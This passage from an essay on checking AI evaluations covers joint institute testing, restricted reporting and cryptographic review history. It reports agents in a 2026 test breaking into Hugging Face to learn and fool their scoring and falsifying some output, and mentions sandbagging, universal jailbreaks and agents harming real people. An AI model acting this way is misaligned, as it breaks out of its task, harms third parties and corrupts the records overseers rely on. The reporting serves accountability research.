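To let others rerun a test, the developer has to keep the tested version, including its filters and system prompt, and let approved testers query it for an agreed period. If the developer publishes a hash of the weights at the time of the first test, an inspector on its premises can later confirm that the stored model is the same one, but a tester who has only a login has to trust the developer on this.

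Security concerns can make a developer unwilling to let outsiders run a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI stopped using the research model mainly responsible on 25 July and moved its weights to restricted storage. Outside researchers began investigating four days later but could not query the model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The lockdown was prudent, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again. METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run every model involved in such an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

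Publishing the harness is easier, and AISI already does so with Inspect. Anyone can check its code for mistakes or use it to test a model they have access to. But an evaluator may have added its own tools or changed the settings, so Inspect alone is not enough to repeat a particular test. The evaluator could also publish its score for an open-weight model on some public practice tasks. If a university gets the same score, it has probably set up the harness correctly. If it then gets a different score for the closed model, the harness is less likely to be the reason.

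Outsiders can also test a claim using only open-weight models. This works best for claims about methods. For example, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer restored the performance of two sandbagging models, and a university could try this on other open models. Outsiders can't use open models to check how often GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks in AISI's test, because another model's rate may be quite different. Open models are also some months behind closed ones, so an open model that fails at a task is weak evidence that a closed one would fail.

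### What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

A second cleared team can rerun a confidential test or try to replicate its result with new tasks. For a rerun, the developer gives both teams the same model version with the same safeguards on or off. Ideally, each team works alone and records its method and score before the two exchange code and logs.

A pilot with public questions shows why the order matters. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on two benchmarks:

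| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension (F1 score) | Method in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

(An F1 score combines how much of the correct answer the model gave with how much of its answer was correct.)

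In the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores were up to 6.5 points apart. They shared code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. If all three had started with Singapore's software and settings, they might all have reported about 90 per cent, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm that score.

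After the correction, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, and the margins of error did not overlap. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples and the British team had not, which may explain the difference.

The American team's score on the reading test was 9.4 points above the British team's, although neither had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time finding instructions that suited the test. The gap was more than 13 times the two margins of error combined, because the margins did not account for differences in prompting. A reader who saw only the British score would have thought it much more certain than it was. The institutes found it helpful to report a range of scores from different prompting strategies. They also discussed pre-registration, which means recording the method before the test, as an evaluator does when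 it publishes a hash.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented the second exercise in Paris. It examined whether results change with the language of the test. The network published results from the third exercise, which was about agents, in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

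One half of the third exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes in other countries graded the transcripts, as did two AI models. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In some cases an agent began a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure, but an AI grader sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

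People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. So two teams can reanalyse the same records and get different scores unless the evaluator also gives them detailed grading rules.

For the other half, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two open-weight models. They first ran an identical baseline, with ten attempts at each task, to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

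Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. But in AISI's later network tests, newer models were still improving at 100 million tokens. An evaluator can't know which settings will matter for the next model, so recording all of them is safer. Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters, so outsiders can't repeat these tests on the same models.

The pilot and the hacking tests used public questions and open models, so they don't show how closely two cleared teams would agree on a secret test of an unreleased model. Even if the teams agreed, the public would still have to trust both of them and the developer that supplied the model.

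### Tests that reveal neither the model nor the questions

Privacy-preserving evaluation is meant for cases where the developer won't share its model and the evaluator won't share its questions. In one method, they agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, calculates a score and outputs nothing else. After both have read the program, they load the encrypted model and questions into a sealed part of a computer that neither can look into. The hardware reports a hash of the program it is running, so both can confirm that it is the one they agreed on.

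A third party could rerun the test this way without being trusted with the model or the questions. But if only the score comes out, nobody can spot a wrong answer key or an impossible task. Releasing the transcripts would solve this but reveal the questions to the developer. The parties also need a way to confirm that the developer has loaded the right model, such as checking its weights against a hash from an earlier test.

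In March 2026 CAISI agreed to research methods of this kind with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data that belongs to different organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says they will use OpenMined's PySyft, among other tools. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that PySyft lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it. The announcement contains plans but no results, and CAISI does not appear to have published any since. It is therefore unclear how well these methods would work for a long hacking test, where the sealed computer might have to contain an entire simulated company.

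### The French certification agency

France already has a system for checking research based on confidential data in other fields. Researchers there can analyse confidential official data through a secure data centre called CASD, but their readers usually can't. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019) describes a solution in which an agency accredited by the data's producers reruns the researcher's code. The agency, cascad, is a non-profit whose funders include the national research centre CNRS and the business school HEC Paris, according to CASD's *Call for projects*.

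CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes how cascad checks results based on confidential data. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the commented code, and a list of the datasets and software versions used. CASD puts the code and the confidential data on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and gives a cascad reviewer access only during the review. The reviewer has accreditation from the Comité du Secret Statistique, the official committee that authorises access to such data. The reviewer runs the code and checks whether it produces the tables and figures in the paper. If it does, the researcher receives a certificate.

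The review should take at most four weeks. cascad charges €500, and CASD charges another €2,000 for every certification after a project's first. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

The design would suit reanalysis of model tests. An evaluator could give an accredited reviewer its transcripts and scoring software. If the software involves no randomness, the reviewer should get exactly the published score. This check would catch an evaluator that misreported its results, but not one whose software was faulty. For example, a reviewer who ran Singapore's original software on its original logs would have certified the wrong score of 89.9 per cent.

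A result is harder to certify when checking it requires rerunning the model, because the model's behaviour varies. Suppose an evaluator reports success in 30 of 100 runs and a reviewer repeats all 100. Chance alone could easily make the two success rates differ by 13 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, several times the price of a French certificate.

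The French system also relies on an official committee to accredit the reviewer. No equivalent body decides who may check a test of a closed frontier model. The developer usually decides, although it has an interest in the result.

### Two accounts of one incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much it matters who selects the records. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to examine how its agents had behaved. They and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August 2026.

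OpenAI had its computer logs and records of the models' training, and its report covers events from May to July. The outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on one week in July. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

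The two reports agree on the main causes but differ on other points:

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was mainly responsible? | An internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved | The same two models, with the research model accounting for about 95% of the agents |
| Did impossible tasks contribute? | Yes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these | Yes. They cite the test designers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit as intended |
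| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it |
| Did the agents falsify records? | They tried, but no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, all from small trials |

Both answers about falsified records could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors see different logs from the transcripts the researchers received. Someone with both sets could compare them, but neither is public. Readers interested in motive can at least consult the passages of the agents' reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim passages, but the company limited them to 30 in public, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of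 the agents' reasoning directly, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains.

Where the reports agree, they confirm each other less than it may seem, because nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their work when writing it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation.

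OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Anyone who receives two overlapping sets of records can use this method to look for omissions.

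The team could not read all the transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do much of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Another team could check the analysis by using a different model on the same transcripts, if OpenAI allowed it.

Hugging Face's records provide more independent confirmation. In July OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's login credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in, so the two companies had identified the same stolen credentials from separate evidence. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that this account includes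 lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose.

OpenAI signed agreements for further outside assessments in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns from OpenAI's staff and can't establish independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI still chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. Readers of Apollo's reports should be able to see where evidence is missing, but they won't be able to check it.

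## Can restricted results inform public debate?

Few of the people affected by an evaluator's findings can check them. Legislators deciding whether to regulate models that are good at hacking, and journalists writing about those models, have to rely on what the evaluator makes public, which may be a full report, a single word or nothing.

### From a full report to silence

Take an invented example. A government team lets a new model attack a copy of a water company's network, which has no human defenders. The model takes control in 4 of 10 attempts with its safeguards off, and in none of 10 with them on. One of the five testers thinks a software fault explains two of the four successes. The team can handle this result in five ways:

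| What the team publishes | What a reader can conclude | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, with attack methods and logs | How the model did, and whether the team scored it fairly | How it would do against a defended network |
| Redacted report, without the methods or the network's weak points | The success rates, the conditions and the reason for one tester's doubts | Whether that tester is right |
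| Summary: "The model can carry out serious attacks on infrastructure" | The team found something worrying | How often the attacks worked, whether the safeguards stopped them and whether the testers agreed |
| Bare designation: the model is "covered" | The model passed some threshold | Where the threshold is, and by how much the model passed it |
| Nothing | Very little | Whether the team tested the model at all |

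The biggest loss of information comes between the redacted report and the summary. A legislator who has read only that "the safeguards were effective" has no reason to ask how strong the evidence is. If the legislator knew that the safeguards had held in ten attempts out of ten, a statistician could explain that the attack could still succeed up to 26 per cent of the time, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen in about one in 20 such tests (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

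If a law attaches duties to a designation, such as stricter security for any covered model, the designation alone can be enough to act on. But it is little help in judging whether the law is good, because outsiders can't argue that the threshold is too high without knowing where it is. Under Executive Order 14409, the public doesn't get even the designation.

Readers can infer something from an evaluator's silence if it withholds results on dangerous models more often than on others. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and the evaluator withholds its results on 18 of them and on 24 of the other 80. A model with no published results then has a 43 per cent chance of being dangerous (18 out of 42). If the evaluator never publishes anything, the chance stays at 20 per cent. An evaluator that wants to reveal nothing therefore has a reason to stop publishing altogether, including its harmless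 findings.

### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes much of what it learns from privileged access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models were completing about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's experts also searched for universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, finding one took them ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

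AISI's report mostly described trends instead of scoring named companies, and it did not print the jailbreaks. A legislator could still conclude from it that safeguards were improving and that none was secure, which is enough to reject a law that relies on safeguards alone. The report was less useful for learning which developer was lagging.

The institute's August 2026 account was more awkward to publish because it concerned AISI's own failure. It covered 122 runs of the hacking tests in which agents had acted against real people. Without the number of runs, readers could not judge whether such behaviour was rare or common. They could also compare the August account with AISI's October account of its new precautions, and judge whether measures such as tighter limits on internet access addressed the failure.

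AISI wrote both accounts itself. They are good evidence that a government evaluator can admit a serious mistake and keep working with developers, but they can't show whether AISI has made other serious mistakes that it did not disclose.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The American centre also used to publish assessments. It released them for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and its work on those models covered security weaknesses that businesses would want to know about. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop issuing public assessments while the government carried out the executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which the Hindustan Times also ran. White House officials also had the centre take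 down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models for the government.

People familiar with the matter gave the *Journal* two explanations. One was growing concern about national security after models such as Mythos. The other, a view held by some officials, was that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Both explanations could be right, but a halt for security reasons in particular should end, at least in part, once officials have decided what is safe to release. The order's deadline for the new testing process passed on 1 August, but an Associated Press story described the centre as still not publishing in November.

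Congress began asking about the missing reports before August, the date given in that story. On 26 June the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, sent Cairncross and the president's science adviser a letter asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. On 3 August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

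Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's announcement of the letter, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). His question covered only part of the halt.

Security is a poor reason to withhold that kind of finding. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and ask it about Tiananmen Square, so an attacker would learn nothing new from a report on its answers. The argument is a little stronger for security flaws in the same models, because a report might show criminals where to look, but businesses can't avoid a flaw they haven't heard of. The best argument for withholding these reports too is that if the centre published on every model except the dangerous ones, people would notice which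 were missing. But that problem mostly concerns unreleased American models. The centre could make it a rule to publish on all models with public weights and no others, so that its silence about a closed model would reveal nothing.

The halt also affects what developers tell the public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models include AISI's findings but not CAISI's. An American legislator who wants a government evaluation of an American model may therefore have to rely on the one from Britain's AISI.

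### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The government has also withheld its rules for reviewing models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted in August that outsiders couldn't tell which "trusted partners" would get models early, or whether these could include foreign governments. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right later urged the White House to release the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that the government should develop such a framework openly.

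The non-profit Protect Democracy filed *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) on 7 August, asking for the framework's text, participating companies and legal authority. It also asked for the terms, members and legal basis of Gold Eagle, the programme for reports of software flaws. It did not get the records, and on 1 September it sued four agencies, including Cairncross's office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

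Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the government's procedure, such as how it decides who gets early access to a model, but not the classified hacking tests or the threshold. It argues that without the procedure, a company left out cannot find out why, Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials are choosing partners out of favouritism. It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and the outside investigators published detailed accounts about six weeks after the attack, but the people working on remedies could not tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

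Timing was part of the case because new models come out every few weeks or months, so information about the government's review of the last one soon loses its value. Congress also faced a possible 30 September deadline for renewing the legal protections that Gold Eagle depends on, and the non-profit asked the court to order the records released by then.

Instead, the two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of Gold Eagle, the documents naming trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. But on 30 October Cairncross's office wrote that it was withholding everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the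 September agreement.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the accompanying index, which describes each record without disclosing its contents:

| Withheld records | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal discussion |
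| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged internal discussion |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners could have a covered model early, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

The most surprising ground for withholding the framework itself is national security, which covers only information that officials have properly classified. In August an unnamed White House official treated the framework as unclassified, telling Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later, which American rules allow under extra conditions. The government also says it cannot release any part of the seven pages separately, a claim a judge could test by reading them in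 private.

The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names. It wrote that the names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Thieves could also use a public list to find organisations that have an unreleased hacking model, and outsiders had already reached Mythos through a contractor. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners, which the government could publish without naming anyone.

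The index shows how much a bare description can reveal. The public now knows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were approving partners for a covered model five weeks before they finished writing the framework. The only record the government offered on legal authority is a draft order, and the index lists no terms of participation for Gold Eagle. A journalist can write a useful story from the index without reading the records.

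Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no court ruling on the Freedom of Information Act exemptions by 6 November. Congress may get the documents first, since agencies cannot use those exemptions to refuse it. The Democrats who won both houses in November have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, and Lau and colleagues quote a joke by Senator Ed Markey that implies there will be many subpoenas. A committee that obtains the framework may still keep it confidential.

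### When publication helps an attacker

Secrecy about test results has advantages. If an evaluator explains how a model broke into a network, a criminal can copy the method with a weaker model or by hand. A report can also expose the limits of what the state can detect. For example, if an evaluator publishes the 12 hacking techniques it tests for, a hostile government that knows a thirteenth learns that the evaluator isn't looking for it. Even a passing grade can help an attacker who knows which test the model passed.

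Biologists have had this argument about research with a more obvious danger. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. More than half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, though it rarely spread from person to person. The teams described the mutations in papers they submitted to *Science* and *Nature*.

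The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers' conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers would get them privately.

Nobody found a workable way to share the details privately. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, flu experts and officials could not see a quick way to decide who would hold the details and who would qualify to receive them, and they favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The details also proved useful for defence, because people monitoring bird flu in the wild could watch for the same mutations. The researchers revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear in his that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it.

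The board reversed its advice at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The board was also weighing new evidence, including a new government policy on overseeing such research, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first advice was wrong.

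The clear advantage of starting with redaction was that the board could reverse its decision, which would have been impossible after publication. The delay held up flu researchers for several months, which is a small sacrifice if the danger is real, but the same delay would be long for a frontier model.

AI evaluators are often in an easier position than the flu board. The mutations were the main finding of the flu papers, so removing them left little that a specialist could use. An evaluator can report that a model took over a network in 4 of 10 attempts without explaining how, and that is most of what a legislator needs. The exception is when a model finds a flaw in software that people use. The people who run the software need the exact details to fix it, so an evaluator that redacts those details has to get them to the right people some other way.

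### How a summary can mislead

A summary can mislead even when it contains no invented facts. On 1 October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later the CIA released a public paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, and found that the public version had lost many of the caveats:

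| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Iraq had continued its weapons programmes | "We judge that" it had | It had, stated as a fact |
| Stocks of chemical weapons | Probably 100 tonnes and possibly 500, but with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes, with no mention of how little the agencies knew |
| Small unmanned aircraft | The Air Force's intelligence chief did not accept that Iraq meant them mainly for chemical or biological attacks | No mention of his disagreement |
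| Aluminium tubes, possibly for enriching uranium | The Energy Department thought they were probably for something else | "Some" specialists disagreed, with no mention of which agency they worked for |

The last omission may have been the most misleading. The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment, so its dissent deserved more weight than one from an agency without that expertise, but readers of the public paper could not know this.

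Officials had begun drafting the public paper months before the estimate and later brought parts of it into line with the classified text. Hardly any of the missing caveats, such as "we judge that," would have revealed a secret. The committee concluded that removing them had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that could not see the original. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

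Members of Congress could read the classified version, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. Giving legislators access to a secret report is not much of a safeguard if few of them read it. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate committee, pressed the CIA to release more, and on 7 October it declassified several further judgments, including that Iraq seemed unlikely for the time being to launch terrorist attacks on the United States. Congress still authorised the war a few days later.

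The same thing could easily happen to a report on a model. Suppose the secret version of the water-company test reads "we judge with moderate confidence that the model could take control of a small, undefended network in some attempts", and the public version reads "the model can take control of infrastructure networks". The public version reveals no more about the attack, but it would lead a legislator to think that the evaluators had shown much more than they had. A summary can also understate the risk, if an official who wants a quick launch keeps the caveats and drops the finding.

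### What a useful restricted report contains

An evaluator can leave out its attack methods and still give legislators and journalists something to work with. A restricted report needs at least the following:

- the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and how long the evaluator had it
- the number of attempts and successes, the computing limit, and the ways in which the test was easier or harder than real life
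- the main judgment in the same words as the secret version, with the same level of confidence
- any disagreement among the evaluators, and what kind of expertise the dissenters have
- what kinds of information are missing, who asked for each removal and on what ground
- whether the missing information would make the model look more or less dangerous
- a date on which the evaluator will reconsider what it has withheld.

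Some of this may be sensitive. If an exact computing limit could help an attacker decide how much computing power to use, the evaluator can give a range. If even the existence of a test is secret, the evaluator can publish a yearly count of the models it has examined and the number that caused serious concern. If it examines only a few models a year, people might guess which ones caused concern, so the count may have to cover a longer period.

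The public report on the water-company test could fit on a page. It would give the results, 4 successes in 10 attempts with the safeguards off and 0 in 10 with them on, and explain that the network had no defenders. It would add that one tester, a specialist in the software involved, attributes two of the successes to a fault. It would also disclose that the team, not the developer, decided to remove the method of attack for security reasons, and that the team would review that decision in a year.

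A criminal would learn very little from that page. A legislator could ask why the team hadn't settled the dispute about the fault, and a journalist could ask the developer how it knows the safeguards would hold on an eleventh attempt. Neither could tell whether the page accurately reflected the secret report without help from someone who had read both and was free to object in public.

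## What does the history of cryptography show about closed and open review?

When an evaluator keeps its evidence secret, the public may wait decades to learn whether its judgement was sound. In cryptography, the NSA and a growing community of academics have examined the same ciphers (methods for scrambling messages with a secret key) since the 1970s. Former insiders, declassified documents and leaks have since revealed much of what the agency knew, so the public can now check its judgement in several well-known cases.

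### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s IBM, with technical advice from the NSA, designed a cipher to protect messages from cash machines. In 1977 it became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness, particularly in the eight tables that each replace six bits with four.

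Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the tables, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team knew by 1974 of an attack called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the tables to resist it.

In this attack, someone encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows what happens to the difference. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they don't. For messages a and b and a key k,

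(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the unknown key drops out. The attacker still has to predict how the difference will pass through the tables. For any given input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and IBM's team made sure that no more than eight of them produced the same output difference. The best guess about one table is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a prediction that has to survive 20 of them is right at most (1/4)²⁰ of the time, or about once in a trillion.

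Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently discovered the method and published it around 1990. To use their attack on DES, an attacker would have to make the victim's machine encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which would take five years at a million a second. *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, adds that DES's tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would have. Coppersmith was defending his own work in 1994, but outsiders had already confirmed his main point.

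IBM's team kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis after talks with the NSA, because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have given up an American advantage. For about 16 years, designers elsewhere did not know to guard against it. One of them worked on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and FEAL prompted the first version of the attack that Biham and Shamir describe in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

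The outsiders were right in a separate dispute over the length of the key. The NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64, and they compromised on 56. A government workshop in 1977 concluded that 56 bits were acceptable but 64 would be better, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), a history by a former NIST official. Two academics, Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, kept challenging the choice for years.

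In 1997 thousands of linked computers found a 56-bit DES key in 96 days by trying one key after another. The next year a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so at the same speed, and after searching the same fraction of the possible keys, that machine would have found a 48-bit key in 13 minutes and a 64-bit key in about 20 months.

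The NSA's secret expertise made the tables stronger, but anyone could work out the number of possible keys without it. The agency may have understood the danger of a short key as well as its critics did. It also reads foreign communications, so it had a reason to prefer a cipher it could break.

### Five experts and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and let officials with a court order decrypt them. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. To reassure the public, the government invited outside experts to examine Skipjack and report what they found.

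Five outside experts accepted an invitation to review SKIPJACK, a cipher designed by the NSA. They met twice, for three days each time, and published *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) five weeks after their first meeting. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from the agency's staff, and looked for a way to attack the cipher with differential cryptanalysis.

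The five reviewers found no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning a way to find the key faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ possibilities. They also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret. But Smid writes that the report changed few minds about the overall process. Readers could not check the work, and one of the reviewers, David Maher, was developing an AT&T telephone device that used the chip. His job gave sceptics another reason to want to see the cipher for themselves, though it does not show that he was wrong.

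Outside researchers could examine the Skipjack cipher from 24 June 1998, when the government declassified it. The dated notes in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) begin the next day. By 2 July the team could take about a million steps to break a version that lacked only three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations.

Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack, first presented in 1999, that works if the first or last round is missing. The attack relies on a difference that can never appear after 24 rounds, whatever the key, so any trial key that produces it must be wrong. The attack rules out about seven-eighths of the keys and then tries the rest. It takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the work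 of trying every key.

The attack did not refute the five experts, because it fails against the full cipher. With all 32 rounds, each pair of messages rules out only about 2¹⁶ keys but takes at least 2³² operations to analyse, so trying every key is faster. The attack was also impractical against 31 rounds, because it needed 2⁷⁸ steps, or about 300 billion trillion.

It did show how small the margin was, which a reader of the 1993 report could not have known. It also showed the limits of the experts' assurance that the NSA had tried all known methods of attack, because outsiders extended a method in a way the agency may not have considered. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier speculated that the technique was new to the NSA, according to *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, another encyclopedia article. The outsiders also had five more years of published research to draw on than the five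 experts had.

Open reviewers make mistakes too. A second academic team published several attacks on shortened versions of Skipjack, and in 2001 another cryptographer found that some of the attacks did not work.

### The flaw in key escrow

The five experts had postponed their review of the rest of the Clipper system, including key escrow, the arrangement that gave officials access to users' keys. Each chip sent a 128-bit field with the encrypted message. The field contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field.

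In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, discovered how to get round this. The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted key, so it relied on the 16-bit checksum, which about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, then communicate with strong encryption that officials could not unlock.

Blaze had no access to the classified cipher. He recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA gave him a device to experiment with and agreed that he could publish his results. He sent data to it through its ordinary interface and watched what it accepted, so he had what AI testers would call black-box access. His finding did not contradict the five experts, who had not yet reported on escrow. But it shows that an approved component can be part of a system that does not work as intended.

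Smid asks whether a larger community could have avoided the flaw. Blaze doubts that a sounder design would have saved key escrow, because the chips were expensive and a database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target.

### A standard with a back door

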